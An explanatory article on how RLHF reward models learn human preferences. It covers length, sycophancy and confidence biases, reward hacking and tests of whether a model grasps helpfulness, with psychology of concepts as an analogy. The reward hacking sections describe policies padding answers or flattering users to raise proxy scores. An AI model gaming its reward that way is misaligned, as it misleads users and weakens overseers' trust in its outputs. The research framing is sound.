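# What length bias and sycophancy show about how reward models represent helpfulness

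## What is a reward model, and which biases does it show?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Researchers have found that many reward models give higher scores to answers that are long, agree with the user or sound confident, even when these traits don't make the answer better. Chatbots pick up these biases in training. The biases also raise the question of what a reward model has learned when it learns to tell helpful answers from unhelpful ones.

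### From comparisons to a score

Developers learn a reward from data because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No fact makes either poem the correct one, but most readers could say which they like more. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers usually discard this and keep only which answer was preferred.

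A reward model normally starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model of this kind built on a language model with 72 billion parameters. The original language model already encodes many features of text, including facts, tone and layout. Reward training can therefore succeed by using any of these features that predict human choices.

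To link scores to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. As Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, points out, its original use was in matching players of games. Applied to answers, it reads

P(answer 1 chosen over answer 2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r1 and r2 are the two scores. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose a reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22. The probability that a person chooses the first answer is then 1/1.22, or about 0.82.

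Training compares this prediction with the person's actual choice. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the person chose the first answer, the loss is 0.20. If the person chose the second, it is 1.70, and the correction to the gap between the scores is more than four times as large. After many thousands of such corrections, the scores predict human choices fairly well. But the loss depends on which answer the person chose and not on why, so any property of the text that helps predict the choice will lower it, whether or not that property helps the user.

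### From a score to a chatbot

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. The simplest way to apply a reward model to it is best-of-N selection, in which developers sample N answers from the policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers nearly always add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

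average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give the solution to this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, if one answer scores 1.5 points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e^3, or about 20. With β at 0.1, the factor is over three million.

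Best-of-N selection stays closer to the starting model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper bound on its divergence from that model of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for a thousand.

For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic check and reward the answers that pass. They still use reward models where no such check exists, mainly for helpfulness in open conversation.

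### Three biases

Length, formatting, agreement and confident wording are surface features, which one can detect in an answer without judging whether it helps the user. Three invented pairs show how each bias works.

A reward model shows length bias when it scores answers of equal quality differently because of their length. Suppose a user asks which command lists hidden files in a Linux terminal. One answer gives only the command, `ls -a`. Another gives the same command but also explains what a terminal is, remarks that hidden files are an important topic and offers further help. The additions are of no use to this user, so a reward model that scores the second answer higher shows length bias. The bias can also run the other way, when a model scores a good answer lower merely because it is long. A longer answer deserves a higher score when the extra length makes it better, as when someone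 asks how to set up a home network and needs a dozen steps.

Suppose a shopkeeper writes that a 20 per cent discount followed by a 20 per cent increase restores the old price, and asks for a sign saying so. One answer confirms the claim and drafts the sign. The other points out that a price of 100 falls to 80 and then rises only to 96, and drafts a corrected sign. The first answer is sycophantic because it agrees with a claim it should correct. If the shopkeeper's arithmetic had been right, agreeing would have been the helpful reply.

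A reward model has a confidence bias if it rewards assured wording whether or not the answer is correct. If someone asks for the longest river in Europe, such a model might score "It is the Danube", which is wrong, above "I believe it is the Volga, though you may want to check", which is right.

All three features are reasonable clues to quality in general but bad ones in these cases. Lamparth and colleagues note that such features carry some information about quality and correlate with one another. Other biases fit the same description. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) lists vague generalities, social stereotypes and excessive formatting, along with wordiness and sycophancy, among the chatbot faults that may come from a flawed reward model.

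### Reward hacking

A reward model that scores long answers slightly too high does little harm until a policy is trained to raise its score. Training can then lead to reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for a goal produces poor results on the goal itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, using a cleaning robot as an example. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot therefore earns 1 point for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, although these are worth 1 and 2 to the owner. The paper defines a proxy as hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

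This is a very strict standard. If every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable, and the definition does not distinguish harmless flaws from ruinous ones. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) seems to fit chatbots better. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some starting policy, and hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than at the start. Length could easily behave like this. When a language model has not been rewarded for length, its longer answers may well be the fuller ones, but once training pushes for length, padding is the easiest way to add words.

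How small can the error be and still do damage? *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into two parts,

r = α q + (1 − α) s,

where q is the true acceptability of the answer and s is a spurious feature that happened to go with reward in the preference data. Let α be 0.9, so that the spurious feature has only a tenth of the weight. A concise answer with q = 0.80 and s = 0.10 scores 0.730. A bloated one with q = 0.75 and s = 1.00 scores 0.775 and wins. The two answers are close in quality and far apart in length, and that is enough. What counts is the weight of a feature multiplied by how far the policy can move it, and a policy can double the length of an answer far more easily than it can double its accuracy.

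Random error in a reward model is less dangerous than bias. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a toy case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each point gained on the proxy brings an average gain of 0.8 points in true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. For optimisation to make answers worse, the reward model must have some other kind of error. An obvious candidate is giving too much reward for a surface feature that the policy can increase almost without limit.

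The penalty for drift helps, but only indirectly. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, it holds the policy near its starting point without correcting any error in the reward, and developers want the policy to move where the improvement is real. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much drift is useful. In its idealised model, where K is the permitted divergence and M is the number of human comparisons, the true gain grows at best with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once K passes roughly log M, further drift brings no real improvement and risks harm. Doubling the useful drift therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons.

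### What comparisons leave open

Training a reward model on many comparisons doesn't guarantee that it will learn the right thing. There are several reasons for this, and some matter more than others.

The mildest ambiguity concerns the zero point of the scale. Adding 10 to both scores in the earlier example gives 12.0 and 10.5, and the probability is still 0.82. Because comparisons are always between answers to the same prompt, they determine a reward only up to a constant that may differ between prompts. A score of 12 for a recipe and 3 for a piece of legal advice does not mean that the recipe is the better answer, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading raw scores as absolute amounts of utility. This ambiguity is harmless for training a policy, because the constant changes the scores of all answers to a prompt equally.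 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the given application.

Whether the size of the gaps between scores matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, which is true for best-of-N selection because only the top-ranked answer is used. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the gaps do matter in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, because the ideal policy depends on e^(score/β), so two reward models with identical rankings can produce different policies.

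The serious ambiguity is which features the score depends on. Suppose that in every preference pair about household repairs, the chosen answer has one more useful step than the rejected one and is 50 words longer. A reward function that scores useful steps, one that scores length, and one that scores both could then fit the data equally well. Their preferences would differ only on a new pair in which one answer is 50 words longer but has no extra step.

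| Reward function | Training pairs: gap in score, probability of the longer answer | New pair: gap in score, probability of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points per useful step | 1.5, 0.82 | 0, 0.50 |
| 0.03 points per word | 1.5, 0.82 | 1.5, 0.82 |
| 0.75 points per useful step plus 0.015 per word | 1.5, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.68 |

The loss on the training pairs is the same in every row, and collecting more pairs of the same sort would not change that. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that training can produce models that perform equally well on new data like the training data but very differently on other data. Pairs in which steps and word count favor different answers would help, provided that people judge those pairs by the steps. If the annotators themselves favor longer answers, a reward model that does the same has predicted their choices correctly,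 and the mistake is treating those choices as a measure of helpfulness.

Real reward models use far more than two features, and nobody can look up their formula in a table. At first, an observer sees only the error, such as a higher score for the padded answer about hidden files. That error rules out a reward that counts only useful steps, but it fits equally well with a reward that counts only words and one that counts both words and useful steps. Length bias, sycophancy and confidence bias all leave the same question open. A reward model's concept of helpfulness may have no core and be only a collection of features that helpful answers tend to share, or it may have a core, with surface features also affecting the score.

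## What would show that a learned concept has a core?

Philosophers and psychologists asked the same question about people long before anyone trained a reward model. Someone who sorts animals into birds and non-birds may be applying a single condition that every bird meets, or may be using a loose set of features that most birds have. It is hard to tell which by watching them sort, and one of the best-known kinds of evidence turned out not to settle the question.

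### Definitions and family resemblances

On the oldest theory, a concept is a definition. The survey *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) gives the usual example of a bachelor, who must be male, adult and unmarried. Each condition is necessary and the three together are sufficient, so every bachelor is a bachelor to the same extent. The definition may still be vague. A black cat is a cat that is black, even though some cats are so dark a grey that nobody can say whether they are black. Borderline cases of helpfulness would therefore not show that helpfulness lacks a core.

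Philosophers have found very few definitions that work. In sections 66 and 67 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argued that many words have no such definition, and used "game" as his example. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess takes skill, other games take luck, and patience has only one player. Wittgenstein said that games resemble one another as members of a family do, some in build, others in eye colour or the way they walk. He compared the concept to a thread that is strong because many fibres overlap, though none runs its whole length. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) describes this structure as a set of items with the elements AB, BC, CD and DE, where each item shares an element with at least one other but no element appears in every item.

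Helpful answers may well share no single feature. A corrected line of code, a few words of condolence and a warning against mixing bleach with ammonia can all be helpful, yet the three texts have almost nothing in common. One could reply that each serves the person who asked. A follower of Wittgenstein would say that this only repeats the word "helpful", while a defender of definitions would say that it identifies the property that matters, even though nobody can detect that property from the text alone.

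### Typical and less typical members

Rosch and Mervis tested Wittgenstein's idea on six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). Each category had 20 members, which earlier subjects had rated for how well they fitted it. Rosch and Mervis gave 400 psychology students six items each and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Two judges then removed clear errors and added attributes to items where the students had obviously overlooked them. Each attribute was scored from 1 to 20 by the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. For example, an attribute shared by 15 vehicles added 15 points to the total for each of them.

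The sums closely matched the typicality ratings, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four of the six categories had only one attribute common to all members, and the other two had none. Even these shared attributes were often useless for telling members from non-members, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis also suggested that people feel sure a common element exists because they think of a category's typical members, such as cars and trucks for "vehicle", and these have a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. Someone who studies only typical helpful answers could similarly mistake clear layout and a friendly tone for the essence of helpfulness.

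Results like these led to prototype theory, which holds that a concept is a weighted list of the features its members tend to have. An item belongs if it has enough of them. One common measure of similarity counts the features that the item and the category share, then subtracts those that only one of them has. Laurence and Margolis apply it with six features of birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. If all features have equal weight, a robin scores 6. A chicken lays eggs but has none of the other five, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4. This explains why people rate robins as better birds than chickens. But a bat flies, is small and eats insects, so it would score 3 − 3 = 0 on the same features, higher than the chicken even though it isn't a bird.

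Smith, Shoben and Rips had proposed a way round this in 1974, in *Structure and Process in Semantic Memory*. Arnould's short reference entry, *feature comparison model*, explains that their theory treats a concept as a list of defining features, which are necessary and sufficient for membership, and characteristic features, which are only typical. People first compare an item with the category on all features at once. If the match is very good or very bad, they answer immediately. If it is middling, they then check the defining features alone. This is why people take longer to agree that a chicken is a bird than that a robin is. The theory also explains how people hedge. They can say that technically speaking a chicken is a bird, because it has the defining features, and that loosely speaking a bat is one, because it has some of the characteristic features.

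Exemplar theories drop the list and hold that people remember individual birds and judge a new animal by its resemblance to them. Such memories can override a rule. *5.3 Theories of Concept Representation*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1991 experiment in which Allen and Brooks taught people to classify richly detailed items by a rule and then showed them new ones. Each new item was a close copy of an old one with a single property changed, so that the rule now put it in the other category. People often went by the resemblance and got the answer wrong, although they had learned the rule.

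### The odd-number experiment

For about a decade, many psychologists took typicality effects as evidence that a concept has no defining core. They reasoned that if people rate apples as better fruit than olives, and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit, then category membership seems to depend on resemblance. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) tested this reasoning on concepts that everyone agrees have a definition. It used odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure, alongside sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable.

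Their first experiment repeated the rating task that Rosch had published in 1973. People gave graded ratings for all eight categories. For instance, they rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34, though both are divisible by two, which is the only criterion. The second experiment measured how long people took to confirm that an item belonged to its category. They answered faster for better examples, in the well-defined categories as well as the others. In the third, new subjects first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree and then rated examples as before. Laurence and Margolis report that every subject said being an even number is all or nothing, yet they still tended to rate 8 above 34.

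An observation supports one theory over another only if it is more likely when that theory is true. Typicality effects appear both for fruit, which may well be a family-resemblance category, and for odd numbers, which certainly are not one. Finding them is therefore almost no evidence about which kind of concept we are studying. This does not show that fruit has a core, only that typicality effects are not good evidence that it lacks one.

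Armstrong and colleagues concluded that ratings of this kind reveal nothing about the structure of concepts. Laurence and Margolis think this goes too far, and they seem to be right. The ratings may reflect a real list of typical features that people have in mind, but that list doesn't determine membership. Laurence and Margolis distinguish properties that are evidence for membership from properties that constitute it. Grey hair and a habit of baking cookies are evidence that a woman is a grandmother, but she is one because she has a grandchild. People can use this evidence every day, and even rate some grandmothers as more grandmotherly than others, without confusing it with what makes someone a grandmother.

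But people who know a rule sometimes still let typical features affect their judgment of what belongs to a category. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) found that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, presumably because two of its three digits are odd. Many people also say that a triangle with three unequal sides is not a triangle. People made these errors even without time pressure and even when they could state the full definition, and a sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798. So even if a surface feature causes a reward model to make a plain error, that does not prove that the model's concept lacks a core.

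### Cores and identification procedures

In *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts* (1981), Osherson and Smith had meanwhile named the division, separating a concept's core from its identification procedure, the quick checks people use to recognize instances. One of their reasons was that prototypes do not combine as concepts do. Under the logic that prototype theorists had borrowed for graded categories, an item cannot be a better example of a striped apple than of an apple. But a striped apple is an excellent example of a striped apple and a rather poor example of an apple. *Combining Prototypes*, by some of the same researchers, offers a better account of such phrases but repeats that a concept contains more than its prototype.

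The division also suggests that in some of the earlier dispute, the two sides were talking about different things. According to Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, those who believed in definitions mostly tried to describe cores and took little interest in identification procedures, whereas ratings and reaction times may reflect those procedures.

Laurence and Margolis raise two objections to dual theories. The first is that a dual theory still needs a definition for the core, and nobody has yet produced one for "game". The second is against treating the way people recognize a thing as part of their concept of it. Two doctors who disagree about the symptoms of measles are disagreeing about the same disease, and either could change her mind about the symptoms without acquiring a new concept. Neither objection does much to weaken the use of the distinction between a core and a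 prototype for reward models. A reward model has a core in the relevant sense only if it represents one property that governs its score, whether or not anyone can put that property into words.

Keil and Batterman's experiment with children, reported in *A Characteristic-to-Defining Shift in the Development of Word Meaning* (1984), comes closest to what one would want to do with a reward model. They told the children short stories about something that had a word's characteristic features but not its defining ones, or the reverse. In one, a smelly, mean old man with a gun in his pocket takes a television that the child's parents have told him he can have. In another, a friendly woman hugs the child and then takes the toilet without permission. Younger children tended to call the man a robber and to deny that the woman could be one. Older children judged by whether somebody had stolen something.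 The change came at different ages for different words, so it was probably not a general improvement in reasoning. A child could have a core for one word and still judge by appearances with another.

This design is better than a rating task because the two hypotheses predict opposite answers. Keil and Batterman would have learned nothing from asking about a typical robber, who is mean, armed and a thief, because both hypotheses predict the same answer for him.

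### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers have drawn the same distinction. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which stars always appear at the bottom left or top right and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly labels every test picture that follows this pattern. But when a star appears in a corner where only moons had appeared, the network labels it a moon, because it has learned positions rather than shapes.

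In Smith, Shoben and Rips's terms, position is a characteristic feature and shape is the defining one. The ordinary test could not show which feature the network used because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so position and shape were still correlated. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data from a different distribution, in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different results. They also warn against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance just as well.

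The parallel with children is imperfect because someone will eventually correct a child who calls a generous but smelly old man a robber. A network gets no such correction if position and shape always vary together in its training pictures, and neither does a reward model trained on pairs like those about household repairs, in which the better answer is always the longer one.

### Three accounts of a reward model

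With these distinctions one can state the rival views of reward models fairly exactly. Let q be the degree to which an answer serves the person who asked, and let f1 to fn be the answer's surface features, such as its length. As a first approximation, the score is

r = c q + w1 f1 + … + wn fn,

where c and the w's are weights.

On the core account, c is positive and all the w's are zero. The model represents one property that makes helpful answers helpful, and length matters only when it changes how well the answer serves the user. On the cluster account, c is zero. The model represents helpfulness only as a weighted collection of features that helpful answers tend to share, much as prototype theory describes the concept of a bird. This account also covers a model that scores answers by their resemblance to remembered ones, since it doesn't represent q either. On the mixed account, c and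 at least some of the w's are positive, so the model represents a core but also uses surface features to score answers.

Real reward models are not linear, and a surface feature may affect the score more in one setting than in another. The formula is still useful for seeing what each view implies and how the mixed account differs from the human case that Osherson and Smith had in mind. A person who has made a hasty judgment can stop and consult the core, but an ordinary reward model has no second step for doing this, so whatever the surface features have added to the score stays in it.

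### Four tests

The first test copies the design of Keil and Batterman's stories. A researcher builds preference pairs in which the better answer has less of some surface feature. Take the mixed scoring rule from the earlier example about household repairs, which gives 0.75 points per useful step and 0.015 per word. If the better answer has two more useful steps and the worse one has 60 more words, the better answer leads by 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 points and is preferred with a probability of about 0.65. With 140 more words, the worse answer leads by 0.6 points. The tipping point is 100 words. A model that fits the core account would have no tipping point, and one that scored only words would always choose the longer answer. By varying both gaps, a researcher can measure how many words outweigh a useful step, which is much more informative than counting failures.

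The second test uses helpful answers that look unusual, such as a brief answer to a simple question, a justified correction or a warranted "I don't know". A low score for these proves little, because 34 also gets a low rating as an even number. The test is whether the model distinguishes them from unhelpful answers that look the same. Suppose one user asks for the capital of Australia and another asks what her own grandmother called her first dog. "I don't know" is a poor reply to the first question and the right reply to the second. Raw scores are not comparable between prompts, so the test compares "I don't know" with a confident alternative in each case, "Canberra" for the capital and an invented name for the dog. On the cluster account, "I don't know" scores below both alternatives by about the same margin. On the core account, it scores below "Canberra" and above the invented name. On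 the mixed account, it does better against the invented name than against "Canberra", but may still score below the invented name.

The third test measures how a reward model's style-matched accuracy changes when developers remove a feature from its score. Style-matched accuracy is the proportion of pairs in which the model picks the better answer when both have the same length and formatting. Subtracting points for length cannot change this figure, because both answers in each pair lose the same number of points. Retraining can, because it may alter what else the model relies on. Suppose the better answer is the more confident one in 60 per cent of matched pairs. A model that relies only on confidence will score 60 per cent, which looks like a modest grasp of quality, but it will fall to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, when researchers also match the pairs for confidence. The cluster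 account predicts a similar decline as developers remove one feature after another. If the model has a core, its accuracy should level off well above chance, and it may even rise if retraining leads the model to rely more on the core.

The fourth test is whether a feature's weight changes sensibly with context. A researcher can add the same 40 words of explanation to an answer under different prompts and record how much the score changes. If the weight changes sensibly, the words should raise the score when a beginner wants to understand a command and lower it when an expert wants only the command. On the cluster account, the change should be about the same under every prompt, while on the mixed account it should vary, but some reward for length should remain where length is useless. A reward model without a core could still pass this test, however. Laurence and Margolis mention that prototypes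 may contain links between features, such as that small birds sing and large ones don't. The model could likewise have learned that long answers go with requests for a guide and short ones with requests for a command. To rule this out, the prompts need reasons for brevity that rarely occur in preference data, such as a user reading the answer on a satellite pager that charges by the word.

| Test | Core account | Cluster account | Mixed account |
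|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and a surface feature favour different answers | The better answer wins, however large the surface gap | The answer with more typical features wins, however large the gap in quality | The winner depends on the size of both gaps |
| Helpful but atypical answers | They score as high as typical answers of equal quality | They lose as much as unhelpful answers that look the same | They lose something, but less than unhelpful answers that look the same |
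| Style-matched accuracy after a feature is removed | High and almost unchanged | Sinks towards 50 per cent as more features go | Stays well above 50 per cent and may rise |
| The same feature in different contexts | Counts only where it serves the user, and can count against an answer | Has a fixed weight, or one that follows patterns in the training data | Weight varies, but some remains where the feature is useless |

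### Results that would not settle the matter

High accuracy on ordinary preference pairs fits all three accounts, for the same reason that the network in Geirhos and colleagues' example did well on ordinary pictures. A strong correlation between length and score also fits all three. Rosch and Mervis found correlations around 0.9 between shared attributes and typicality, but even a reward model with a perfect core would probably score long answers higher on average wherever longer answers really are better.

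If an experiment holds quality fixed and finds length bias, the result is evidence against the pure core account but, like the padded answer about hidden files, is consistent with the other two. When both answers have equal quality, the term c q in the formula cancels out of the comparison, so no number of such experiments can show whether c is zero. To test that, the experimenter has to vary quality as well.

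Every reward model of the usual kind has a single direction in its internal activity that predicts the score almost perfectly, because its last layer turns the internal state into one number. A researcher who finds this direction may mistake it for a core, even though the score could be a weighted sum of twenty surface features. The direction would be evidence of a core only if it tracked quality in cases where the surface features did not.

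Finally, a reward model might have a core that is not helpfulness. If hurried annotators tend to choose whatever impresses them at a glance, the model could learn to represent that one property, and it would score long, agreeable and confident answers highly because they impress. Such a model would fail many of the conflict tests even though its concept was unified. But it should not reward padding too clumsy to impress anyone, or flattery so heavy that it is embarrassing, whereas a model that added up a cluster of separate features would still reward both.

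## Why do reward models favour longer answers, and when is that a mistake?

Researchers have measured length more than any other surface feature, partly because a program can easily count words. Early results suggested that reward models rewarded little besides length. Later experiments found some reward models that wrongly favoured shorter answers, and part of the preference for longer answers turned out to be justified.

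### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and then policies in three settings. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to open questions, and human annotators chose between them. The Stack Exchange data has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD has 40,000 conversation pairs with no human labels. A language model wrote both answers, and the rejected one came from a prompt with an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful.

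For each prompt, Singhal and colleagues took eight answers and correlated the reward model's score with length. The average correlation was between 0.55 and 0.72. Reinforcement learning then made the policies' answers longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from the added length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, scores hardly rose within bins, which suggests that most of the gain there came from longer answers.

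| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over the starting model, trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
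| Wins over the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. The share was 15 per cent when a stronger penalty for drift kept the lengths closer together. The Stack Exchange answers were already near the maximum length at the start, so the policy could gain less reward by making them longer.

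The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|. This reward depends only on an answer's length and is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT. Policies trained on this reward beat the starting model about as often as those trained on a learned reward.

The judges in these contests were language models standing in for human annotators, and a preference for long answers can't fully explain their choices. Singhal and colleagues also tested the longest of eight answers from the starting model. These answers were longer than those of the policies trained on length, but they won only 48 per cent of contests on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length-trained policies did better because they were penalised for drifting from the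 starting model. A policy that repeats itself drifts far, so describing more may have been the way to write longer answers with the smallest penalty. Without the penalty, the win rates of the length-trained policies fell to 53 and 51 per cent.

The accuracy of these reward models shows that they did more than count words. On RLCD, the reward model was right in 80 per cent of pairs, while always picking the longer answer would be right in 63.1 per cent. On WebGPT the margin was only about six points, so the reward model had learned little beyond length. The training experiments mainly show which part of the score is easiest for a policy to raise, and a reward model may represent a good deal that the policy never exploits.

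In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also found that scores rose with length in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They treated length as a confounder, an unwanted influence on the learned reward that is entangled with the qualities people want.

### From a slight preference to a fixed rule

People favour longer answers much less strongly than reward models do. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 votes by users who compared two chatbots. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the chosen answer was the longer one in 58 per cent of test pairs. How does a preference of this size lead to a correlation of 0.72?

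Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose a reward model can see only which of two answers is longer, and people chose the longer one in 60 per cent of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model the loss is lowest when the longer answer's lead, w, satisfies sigmoid(w) = 0.6, which gives

w = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

If raters prefer the longer of two answers 60 per cent of the time, a reward model that gives the longer answer a 60 per cent chance of being preferred is forecasting correctly. But a ranking depends only on which score is higher, so the model ranks the longer answer first every time. A test of accuracy would not discourage this, because always picking the longer answer is right 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking it in a random 60 per cent of pairs would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time.

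How strongly a policy favours long answers depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a short answer or a long one. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the long answer by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to one and the policy gives the long answer 60 per cent of the time, as often as annotators chose it. If β is 0.1, the odds are 58 to one and it gives the long answer 98 per cent of the time. At 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the odds would be about 25,000 to one, so the policy would almost never give the short answer, even though annotators chose it in two pairs out of five.

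Length is easy for a reward model to learn, although a real one has access to much more information and does not always rank the longer answer first. Singhal and colleagues recorded the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in every training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which suggests that the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not people had chosen it. A minority of easy pairs therefore seems to have strongly influenced the rule that the model applied to the rest.

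Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn to prefer lists from a small share of its training data. They trained a reward model on data without any lists, then had it compare answers with and without list formatting. It scored the list higher in 51 per cent of cases. When they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 per cent. In ordinary data, longer answers win much less consistently than the lists did in those pairs, but nearly every pair differs in length, so the model can learn the preference from almost all of the data.

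### Reward models that penalise length

Singhal and colleagues studied reward models they had trained themselves, each on one dataset. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models that other developers had released. One dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older language model. The other four are recent and rank among the best: three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

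Fein and colleagues tested reward models on grade-school maths problems, because a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same Llama model then rewrote the correct solution at much greater length (477 words), keeping the answer. Each reward model scored all three versions, and the researchers counted how often each correct version scored higher than the incorrect one.

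| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats incorrect one | Verbose correct solution beats incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, so its 84 per cent on the verbose solutions doesn't show skill at maths. The experiment had no verbose incorrect solutions, but the model would presumably have scored those highly too, since it couldn't tell right from wrong when length was similar.

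All four recent models did the opposite. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points, so on at least a quarter of the problems it scored the incorrect solution below the concise correct one but above the verbose correct one. Some deduction for verbosity would be reasonable, since few people want a 477-word solution to a school maths problem. But someone who asks for a solution is worse off with a wrong one, however brief. Fein and colleagues similarly allow length to affect scores, as long as verbosity alone does not make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer.

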